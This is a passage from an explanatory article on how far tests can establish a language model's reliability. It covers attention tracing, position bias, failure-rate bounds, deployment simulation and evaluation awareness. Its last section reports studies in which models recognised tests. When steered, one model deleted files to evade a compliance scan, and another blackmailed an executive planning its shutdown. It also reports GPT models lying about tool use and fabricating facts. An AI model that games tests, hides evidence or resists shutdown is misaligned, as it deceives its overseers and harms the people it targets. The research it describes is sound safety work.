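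2. Run the original model on the prompt. Fix all the attention weights, and the numbers that normalise the vectors, at the values from this run. Wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's, add an error term to make up the difference.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the score of the next token. Because the attention weights are fixed, these contributions simply add up.
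4. Remove the minor contributions. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and errors in the diagram and loses about a fifth of the behaviour it explained.

Without error terms, the best substitute for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. Adding error terms forces the outputs to match, so the graph is still a hypothesis, which researchers check by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model. One layer later, the effects of these changes were similar to those predicted from the graph (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew over further layers.

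Fixing the attention weights leaves out the reason for them. Take the three-position head from the previous section, with weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Once these are fixed, its output is

0.665 v₁ + 0.245 v₂ + 0.090 v₃,

where v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the value vectors. The queries and keys have disappeared from the calculation. If a word affected the answer only by changing a key, and so drew attention to a position, the graph shows no contribution from it.

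Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it continued with "Sally". Their attribution graph showed that this "Sally" came from the earlier one. It didn't show that the model looked there because the name had followed "Aunt", which is the behaviour that defines an induction head. In another test, a multiple-choice question asked which year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many such cases the graphs are "essentially useless".

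Researchers still use the simplification. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), for example, builds its graphs with attention held constant.

### Tracing a score to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part. If the vector at each position is a sum of features, an attention score splits into one term for every pair of features:

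score(i, j) = Σₘ Σₙ aₘ bₙ (qₘ · kₙ) / √d + bias and error terms

Here aₘ is the strength of feature m at the attending position and qₘ is the query that this feature would produce alone. For feature n at the other position, bₙ and kₙ are the corresponding strength and key. With a hundred active features at each position, a single score has 10,000 terms, so researchers list the largest. They also calculate how much each head contributed to each link in the graph to decide which heads to examine.

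For the second "Aunt", the important heads combined two searches, one for any name and one for the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys at "Sally", in the selected heads only. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead. The researchers had to change between 3 and 10 per cent of all heads to get this result, probably because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many changes.

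In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to an option because "correct answer" features were active there. Moving these features to a wrong option changed the model's answer.

The method also uncovered a mechanism that nobody had predicted. When the model was asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the two matched, and others did so if they clashed. The model didn't seem to recall the colour of a banana and compare it with the one in the question. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the heads' queries changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads helped to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

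A position's attention weight depends on the scores of all the positions, so a head may attend to it because its score is high or because the others are low. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the features that lowered the competing scores. Many models also encode position in the queries and keys after computing them from the residual stream, so part of the score doesn't come from features. Error terms can also hide earlier steps, and in the multiple-choice example they hid much of how the model had worked out which answer was correct.

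Sometimes a head attends to a position because of a feature unrelated to the word there. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in a text about a trip to Zambia, where a head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a", and the later head seemed to respond to places that didn't belong together. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight to 0.08.

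Other methods avoid some of these limits. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits the space of queries and keys into a few readable parts without first training a set of features. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, presented at a 2026 conference, identifies the signals that cause a head's attention from a single run of the model, without using a substitute model.

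Another approach is to change the model so that there is less to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains an existing model further so that each head attends to far fewer positions. After this training, five late attention components carried 80 per cent of the link from "large" to the answer "small" in a task about opposites, and the features involved agreed with those Kamath and colleagues found. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that such models perform almost as well as the originals. However, the resulting graph describes the retrained model, and the original may have used more routes.

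A full substitute for attention layers would be more useful, but those built so far are imperfect. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) presents one for a chess model that accounted for over 60 per cent of the variance in every layer's output and did worst in the middle layers.

### Position and length

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) reported that language models used information best when it was near the beginning or end of a long input. Newer models vary widely in how position affects them. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues placed school mathematics problems at the end or in the middle of inputs of about 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. The surrounding text was other mathematics problems, with or without solutions. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the target problem moved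 from the end to the middle.

| Model | 8,000 tokens, solved problems | 32,000, solved | 64,000, solved | 8,000, unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −12 | −24 | −88 | −76 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −8 | −16 | −32 | −56 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −2 | −2 | −4 | −32 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | −2 | +2 | −20 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0 | +2 | +2 | −36 |

On 64,000-token inputs, MiMo-v2-Flash scored 96 per cent when the problem came at the end and 8 per cent when it came in the middle, so a company that tested only the end position would miss the drop. Length alone had little effect here, since all nine models in the study scored at least 86 per cent at every length when the problem came after the solved ones.

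Three of the four newer models, listed last in the table, had almost no trouble when the surrounding problems were solved, but all four did worse when those problems were unsolved. One reason may be that they answered the wrong question. In the five older models, 76 per cent of wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem when the target problem was in the middle, compared with 22 per cent when it was at the end. This failure is different from overlooking a fact, and it may result as much from an ambiguous prompt as from attention.

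Each figure comes from 50 problems, so one answer changes it by two percentage points and small differences are not meaningful. Of 27 comparisons with solved problems, six passed a strict test of statistical significance. Zhang and colleagues tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Few other results could settle the question, because none of the 11 long-input benchmarks they examined controlled all three of the reasoning task's position, the surrounding text and the length.

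A low score for the middle of a prompt doesn't mean that a model ignores it. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) warns that some people conclude they can shorten a prompt by cutting out the middle, which removes the answer if it was there.

Researchers have proposed several causes of position bias. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) lists studies that attribute the bias to extra attention at both ends of the input, to the early layers, and to the first tokens, including attention sinks. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) points out that the bias varies with the model, input length and task, and that test scores can't show how individual layers treat each position.

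*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues that the architecture itself favours both ends of the input, even before training. Suppose an untrained model has two layers and four tokens, and each token attends equally to itself and all earlier ones. Each layer gives half the weight to this average and half to the vector already in the residual stream. Even without position encoding, the four tokens then contribute about 26, 19, 16 and 39 per cent of the final vector at the last position. The last token has the largest share because the residual stream carries it forward directly. The first token has the next largest share because every other token also attends to it, so it reaches the last position by more routes.

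The paper reports the same shape in a model during its first 100 training steps, with the dip in the middle growing relatively deeper. It calls the effect a structural inevitability but does not test the theory in large trained models. The results for GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6 suggest that training can overcome most of the disadvantage, at least when the surrounding text isn't confusing.

No one has traced the failures in the table to particular heads. Zhang and colleagues used the models through their developers' APIs, so they had no access to activations. Heads that attend over long distances are also among the least studied, according to Luger and colleagues.

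### Searching for patterns automatically

A large model has thousands of attention heads, too many for researchers to study by hand. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) checked every head in models with 51 million to 7 billion weights for six known patterns, such as attending to the previous token or to an earlier copy of the current one. A head matched a pattern if it gave the expected position at least 30 times the attention that position would get if attention were spread evenly. In several of the larger models, at least 70 per cent of the heads were classed as attending to the first token. In every model, a group of three to six induction heads was necessary for repeating patterns.

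Xu estimates that 17 to 19 per cent of heads do identifiable specialised work, but this figure doesn't hold for every model. The share of heads that scored above chance on the induction pattern was 4.7 per cent in one model with a billion weights and 25.8 per cent in another. Researchers also can't reuse a list of heads after retraining a model. When Xu trained the same small model six times, changing only the random seed, it learned the same task with different heads each time.

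A search limited to six patterns will miss any others. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, instead treated attention maps as images. They collected 72 million maps from StarCoder2, a family of code models, as it completed Java programs. They hid half of each image and trained a vision model to fill in the missing parts, then grouped the maps that the vision model represented in similar ways.

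Katzy and colleagues found that the same groups of similar attention maps recurred across many inputs to StarCoder2. A predictor using these patterns identified whether the model's completion was correct with 55 to 70 per cent accuracy, depending on the task. Switching off a few of the attention heads that the predictor relied on raised StarCoder2's accuracy by 13.6 per cent, but switching off too many made it collapse. The maps therefore contain some information about errors, though at 55 per cent it is too little to be useful. The inputs were only 256 tokens long and all in one programming language. Katzy and colleagues say a more detailed classification is still needed, and grouping similar maps doesn't explain what information the heads move or why.

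A correct label may describe only part of what an attention head does. Luger and colleagues examined a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had linked to measuring the width of a line of text. That head also connected the pieces of long words and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Another head, known for choosing answers in multiple-choice tests, more generally copied whatever content the model had marked as relevant. None of the examples that activated it most strongly was a multiple-choice question.

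Some functions may be spread over several heads, so that no single head can be understood alone. Luger and colleagues suspect that this happens but know of no confirmed case in a real language model. They also have no method for splitting a head with several functions into separate parts. Even the simplest function can have unexpected limits. The line-width head seemed to connect the two tokens of any year from 1000 to 1999, and the feature pairs supported this. When Luger and colleagues tested each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

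## How much a passed output test proves

Luger and colleagues could test one attention head on every year in their range, but nobody can test a whole language model on every input. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 3 × 10²³ different five-token prompts, and trying them all at a billion per second would take ten million years. An output test therefore covers only a tiny sample of the possible inputs, and passing it does not show how the model arrived at its answers or how often it would fail on other inputs.

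### Same answers, different mechanisms

Even a test of every possible input may not identify the mechanism. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Their networks used 59 numbers instead of 12, so there were only 3,481 possible sums to check. Two networks got every sum right by different methods.

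Both networks placed the numbers around circles. The first used what Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm, which adds the angles of the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, 1 is at 30° and 3 is at 90°, so the angles add up to 120°, the position of 4.

The second network used the pizza algorithm, which finds the point halfway between the two numbers. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum from the slice that contains the midpoint. The clock algorithm adds angles, which requires multiplication, and attention can provide that. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which a feed-forward part can compute easily. The network with normal attention learned the clock algorithm, and the one whose attention weights Zhong and colleagues had fixed learned the pizza algorithm.

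For inputs a and b, the two algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b) / 2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w turns a number into an angle, so on a 12-hour clock w is 30° per hour. The factor that both formulas share equals 1 for the right answer. The table shows the right answer's score for four pairs of numbers that add up to 4.

| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Clock score | Pizza score |
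|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 + 3 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 12 + 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 + 11 | 1 | 0 |

The pizza algorithm fails on 5 + 11 because the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. The trained network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair far apart on one circle is closer together on another.

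A user cannot tell the two networks apart from their answers alone, but can from their scores, at least after working out what pattern to look for. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the second network, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75 per cent.

The difference also matters if someone alters the networks after testing them. With only one circle left, the pizza network got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero when the two numbers differed by certain amounts. The clock network's accuracy didn't depend on how much the numbers differed.

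Later papers dispute whether these are two different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that both networks use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by combining partial information about it. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that the pizza's disc is a flattened version of a more general shape, and that all these networks turn that shape into scores in the same way. So whether they count as one algorithm or two depends on how detailed the description is. The two networks still fail differently when damaged, which a tester would want to know.

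Many other networks with perfect scores remain unexplained. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did.

Large models raise the same problem. Llama 3.1 8B can say which month comes six months after August. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), it reuses a single base-10 addition mechanism for months, weekdays and ordinary sums. Researchers also know that language models represent months on a circle with 12 positions, so one would expect the model to count round that circle. Both methods give the right answer, "February", so the output doesn't show which one the model used.

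The mechanism matters even to someone who cares only about outputs when two models agree on the tested inputs but disagree on others. A network that has memorised its training sums answers them as well as one that can add. Testing new sums will distinguish the two networks only if the test includes some that the memorising network gets wrong.

### The rule of three

Statistics can limit how often a model fails without identifying its mechanism. Suppose that a model fails on a share p of all requests, and that a tester draws n requests at random. The chance that every one succeeds is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants the largest p that would still produce a clean run at least 5 per cent of the time, so

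(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3 / n.

By the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n after n trials without a failure.

| Trials, all successful | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures per day at a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
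| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If a model passes ten thousand trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, or 300 failures a day at a million queries a day. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true rate may be zero. The test can easily miss failure rates well below that limit. A model that would fail 100 times a day has a 37 per cent chance of passing all 10,000 trials, and one that would fail ten times a day has a 90 per cent chance. If one of the 10,000 trials fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, or 470 failures a day.

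A 99 per cent bound replaces 0.05 with 0.01 in the calculation, which gives 4.6/n, so reaching the same bound takes only about 50 per cent more trials than at 95 per cent.

### What the bound assumes

The formula multiplies together the chances of success on each trial, which is correct only if the trials are independent. Suppose a tester writes 100 questions and runs each one 100 times. If the model always passes or always fails a given question, the repeats add no information. The test then has 100 independent trials rather than 10,000, and the bound is 3 per cent, or 30,000 failures a day. Paraphrases of the same question cause a milder version of the problem.

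Retesting after a failure also weakens the result. If ten versions of a product all fail on 3 requests in 10,000, each has a 5 per cent chance of passing 10,000 trials, so the chance that at least one of them passes is 40 per cent. A company that keeps adjusting its system prompt until the product passes may only have been lucky, and if it uses the same questions every time, it may also have tuned the product to those questions.

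For a passed test to predict how a model behaves in use, the test requests must come from the same distribution as users' requests. Small differences, such as whether a problem comes in the middle or at the end of a long prompt, can matter a great deal. Users also change what they ask. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, notes that performance can decline when the data change, even if processor and memory use stay normal. Some models recognise tests and behave differently in them.

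Finally, the formula assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only a share s of them, the bound becomes 3/(s · n). A grader that misses half the failures doubles the ceiling from 300 a day to 600. False alarms create extra work. If one reply in 10,000 is bad and the grader wrongly flags one good reply in 1,000, someone has to read about 11 flagged replies in every 10,000 to find the one bad one.

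Meeting all these conditions at once is difficult. A developer can draw test prompts from real traffic, but it then needs an automatic grader for the replies. Experts can grade more carefully, but they cannot grade three million replies.

### Forecasting behaviour from real conversations

OpenAI has tried to solve the distribution problem by building its tests from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations that ChatGPT users had with one model and used them to forecast how often the next model would misbehave. The method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

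1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying information, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. Let the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Count each known kind with a grader, which is another model with fixed instructions. The resulting rates are the forecasts.
5. After the release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare.

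The study used about 1.3 million conversations from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories, eleven of which concern disallowed or sensitive content, such as harassment. Most of the other nine concern misaligned behaviour, such as inventing the result of a web search.

Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation's forecasts with those from an older method, which covers nine of the 20 categories and tests new models on prompts that made earlier models misbehave. They first checked whether each method correctly predicted if a behaviour would become more or less common. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation was right 12 times (92 per cent) and the older method 7 times (54 per cent). The gap was much narrower when smaller changes were included, with deployment simulation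 right in 20 of 27 cases and the older method in 16. Across all 20 categories, deployment simulation predicted the direction of the larger changes 84 per cent of the time.

Three of the older method's six misses came from extremist content. The method measured an unsafe rate of 0.0 per cent there for all four models, so it predicted no change. In real use, the rate went from 0.1 to 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000 replies. By the rule of three, a test that finds no failures can't rule out a low failure rate, and these test prompts were also not a random sample of what users asked.

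Deployment simulation also predicts the rates themselves. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, as incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

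The first two forecasts were excellent, but the last, for calculator hacking, was the worst of all, about 21 times too low. In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched the web. At a million replies a day, the forecast implies 17 incidents a day, and the real rate implies 352. Assuming no change since GPT-5.2 would have given 110.

That simple assumption was generally hard to beat. Deployment simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score, which measures how improbable each forecast made the observed counts, was slightly worse. Many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so the last known rate was often a very good forecast. Deployment simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. It seems most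 useful for warning of large changes, when developers most need a warning.

Because of their timing, the forecasts are somewhat weaker evidence than true predictions. The team registered its first forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, it improved the method and registered new forecasts before anyone on the team had looked at the results. After seeing the results, it corrected errors in the figures for both comparison methods. Deployment simulation still beat the older method's estimated rates in six of nine categories, but the team no longer treats this as a confirmed result. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

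To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. The prompts then matched real use exactly, so any remaining error had to come from elsewhere, such as tools that worked differently in the simulation. These mismatches caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because a developer can fix a faulty simulation more easily than predict what users will ask.

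Behaviour also varied while a single model was in use. For the typical category, the rate varied more within a release than between releases, although updates to the system prompt may explain part of this. A forecast that was accurate in the first week of a release could therefore be wrong by the sixth.

The study excluded business accounts, API traffic, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The results therefore provide little evidence about a company that calls the model from its own software.

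### New behaviours and the realism of tests

A grader can count only what its instructions describe, so Williams and colleagues also searched for behaviours that nobody had listed. They report that a search of simulated conversations would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it. They found no new type of behaviour in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4.

Under the rule of three, 700,000 clean conversations would give a bound of 0.4 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues use a threshold of 2.9 per 100,000, about seven times higher, because they allow for up to ten new types of behaviour and assume that the search detects a new behaviour only if it occurs at least ten times. They also assume that the search never misses a behaviour that occurs that often. The only evidence for this is calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

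Using real conversations also reduced evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured this awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade the work.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate detector classes the conversation as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
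| The written reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| The written reasoning contains metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The second-row figures for traditional tests cover only alignment tests, because the model's output never mentioned an alignment test during tests of ability. On all three measures, the figures for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones. The detector apparently relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, which real conversations rarely contain.

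Agents that use tools are harder to simulate. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used the company's coding agent, Codex. A third model then had to pick the real continuation of a session over a simulated one, a task where guessing would be wrong 50 per cent of the time. It picked the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time at first, and 49.5 per cent once the imitating model had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

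Outsiders can use the method with public data, but less accurately. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9 per cent of the time about which of two models would do better, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

### Failures too rare to sample

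Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million. The chance of missing it is about 90 per cent. They suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting for the oversampling, and they cite several papers on estimating rare outputs.

Suppose 1 per cent of requests are about dangerous chemicals, and the model fails on one in 1,000 of those and never on anything else. The overall failure rate is then one in 100,000. A random sample of 10,000 requests contains about 100 on chemicals, so it will probably contain no failure. If the tester instead draws 5,000 requests about chemicals and 5,000 from the rest, the chemical requests should produce about five failures. Multiplying their failure rate (5/5,000) by their share of all requests (1 per cent) gives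 the correct overall rate.

This works only for failures that the tester expects. The tester learns much more about chemicals but less about the remaining 99 per cent of traffic. The other 5,000 requests, drawn from that traffic, were clean, so the bound on its failure rate is 3/5,000. That still allows about 590 failures in a million daily requests, nearly twice as many as 10,000 clean random trials would allow.

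Testers can also measure the probability of a bad reply to each prompt instead of waiting for one to occur. A prompt that produces a harmful reply once in 100,000 attempts will look safe in 100 attempts, but a tester who can see the token scores can calculate the probability directly. The tester can then check how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts. For example, it might be one in a million among 100 prompts, one in 100,000 among 1,000 and one in 10,000 among 10,000. If this trend continues, the worst of a million prompts would have a one in 100 chance of producing a harmful reply.

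Such a forecast can predict failures that no practical test would show, but it relies on the trend continuing. It can completely miss a failure that depends on one unusual phrase, because none of the sampled prompts has even a slightly raised probability of causing it. The tester must also specify the bad reply in advance. If the new model is the first to have a particular tool, old conversations may contain nothing that would trigger a failure involving that tool.

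### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A model can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Testers often use this setting so that the model always picks the most probable token, which in theory makes its replies repeatable. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab reports that it sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

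All 1,000 replies had the same first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, but once two replies differ in one token, the model generates each later token from different preceding text.

The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two fours first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. The resulting differences in a model's scores are tiny, but they can reverse the order of two nearly tied candidates.

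A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. A user's reply can therefore depend on how busy the server is, which the user cannot see. Many engineers instead blame the order in which a graphics processor's parallel units finish. Thinking Machines Lab found that this plays no part in normal use, because a server that receives exactly the same set of requests produces exactly the same replies.

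The lab rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch. All 1,000 replies were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short replies took 61.5 per cent longer with the best version of the fix (42 seconds) than without it (26 seconds). LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35 per cent for a later version. Many providers would probably still find that slowdown too great.

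*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a model's replies can change with the batch size and with the number and version of the GPUs. The problem is worse in models that write out their reasoning, where a small rounding difference early on can lead to different reasoning and a different answer. A model may therefore behave differently in a test on a quiet server than it does at the busiest time of day, and an engineer who replays a failed request may not see the failure again.

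Repeatable replies make failures easier to study but don't make them less common. A deterministic model that gets a question wrong gets it wrong every time, so running the same prompt 1,000 times counts as only one trial under the rule of three.

### Right once and right every time

Most benchmarks report how often a model is right on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently models are right. The exam has 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them in a picture. The prompts come in families of four close variants. In the strictest measure, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers every variant correctly on each of four tries.

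The five best of 18 models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single tries. On the strict measure, which requires a correct answer every time, they averaged 85.8 per cent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. They could nearly always answer correctly at least once in four tries, so they had the ability but didn't use it reliably. Across all 18 models, the gap between being right at least once and being right every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

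These figures also show that errors cluster in certain families. If a model were right 97 per cent of the time and its errors fell at random, it would answer four variants correctly on all four tries each only 61 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁶). The measured average is much higher. Clustering helps users whose questions lie outside those families, but it also means that 16 answers from one family give testers much less evidence than 16 independent trials would.

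Humanity's First Exam doesn't show how often models fail on ordinary requests, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. The questions are therefore harder for models than a random sample of easy ones. According to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, models improved significantly on the exam over the previous six months, so this difference in difficulty may not last.

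Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text questions, so a company can't count on longer reasoning to make a model reliable at reading images.

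## When outputs misrepresent what the model is doing

More tests give a tighter bound on a model's failure rate, but only for failures that the tests can reveal. A model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested, or misbehave only under a condition that no test prompt contains. Testers often read a model's written reasoning to find out how it reached an answer, but that reasoning may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

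### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness matters only if it changes behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises four out of five tests, testers will measure a rate of 1 per cent. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would make that estimate more precise but would not correct it.

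Testers can discard runs in which the model says it is being tested, but the model may also recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic looked for this unspoken awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing the model in 2025. It published the results at release in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, its report on the model's tests.

The main test had 100 artificial scenarios that tempted the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned action in any of them, but more than 80 per cent of the time it said that the situation looked like a test. Fewer than 20 runs had no such remark, and even 20 runs without a misaligned action are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

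Anthropic then used steering to weaken the model's internal representation of being tested:

1. Researchers chose 14 vectors that seemed related to evaluation awareness. Ten were features, such as one for "fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences between the activations for two opposite prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".
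2. They steered the model away from one vector at a time, at every token position.
3. They ran the scenarios again, left out garbled replies and counted the misaligned actions.
4. As a control, they did the same with ten randomly chosen features.

Steering against any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. Most vectors produced misaligned actions in 0 to 5 per cent of runs, and the highest rate was 8 to 9 per cent. The random features produced none. The effect was much smaller on two other sets of scenarios.

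| Scenarios | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misaligned, normal | Misaligned, highest with steering | Misaligned, older Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | A few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 worked for a company and had passed the company's confidential techniques to students. It learned that a compliance scan was coming and that it could delete the files without leaving a record. Without steering, it refused to delete them and said it would be open about what had happened. When researchers steered it away from the idea of being tested, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Its unsteered reply had not mentioned a test, so awareness of being tested may have influenced the refusal without appearing in the text.

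### What the steering experiment shows

The experiment is good evidence that Sonnet 4.5's perfect score depended partly on representations related to being tested. It does not show that the model would misbehave 8 or 9 per cent of the time in real use.

Steering can put a model into a state that never occurs naturally, and odd behaviour may just be a sign of damage. The steered model deleted the files without discussing the decision, which is unusual even for misaligned runs, and Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have made its reasoning worse. The random features partly address this objection. They had the same length as the other feature vectors, so steering of that strength alone isn't enough to cause misbehaviour. But Anthropic did not match the lengths of the four vectors made from pairs of prompts, so the control is weaker for those. It also adjusted the steering strength by hand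 to get large effects without incoherent text, and the 8 to 9 per cent is the highest result from 14 vectors.

A vector might also combine the idea of a test with the idea of behaving well, so removing it would remove both. Anthropic considers this less likely because the prompts and features don't refer to good or bad conduct.

Some evidence doesn't depend on steering. Anthropic ran an earlier version of the model 1,000 times and recorded how active four of the features were. Among the runs that didn't mention a test, the features predicted which would be misaligned slightly better than chance, but explained only a small part of the variation.

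Anthropic found no evidence that Sonnet 4.5 was trying to fool its testers, and the steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions instead of pursuing aims of its own. Recognising a test may make the model's ethical principles more prominent. Even in that case, the test would underestimate how often the model misbehaves when those principles are less prominent.

The highest steered rate was still below the older model's normal rate, so awareness probably accounts for only part of the improvement. However, the main scenarios closely resembled ones Anthropic had used in training, which could also have helped Sonnet 4.5 do well. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, could not rule out that awareness contributed to the model's low rates of deception.

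Anthropic later tested the same idea with a different method. According to NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching*, Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in a scenario where an executive planned to shut it down, but it sometimes did when researchers switched off internal patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional".

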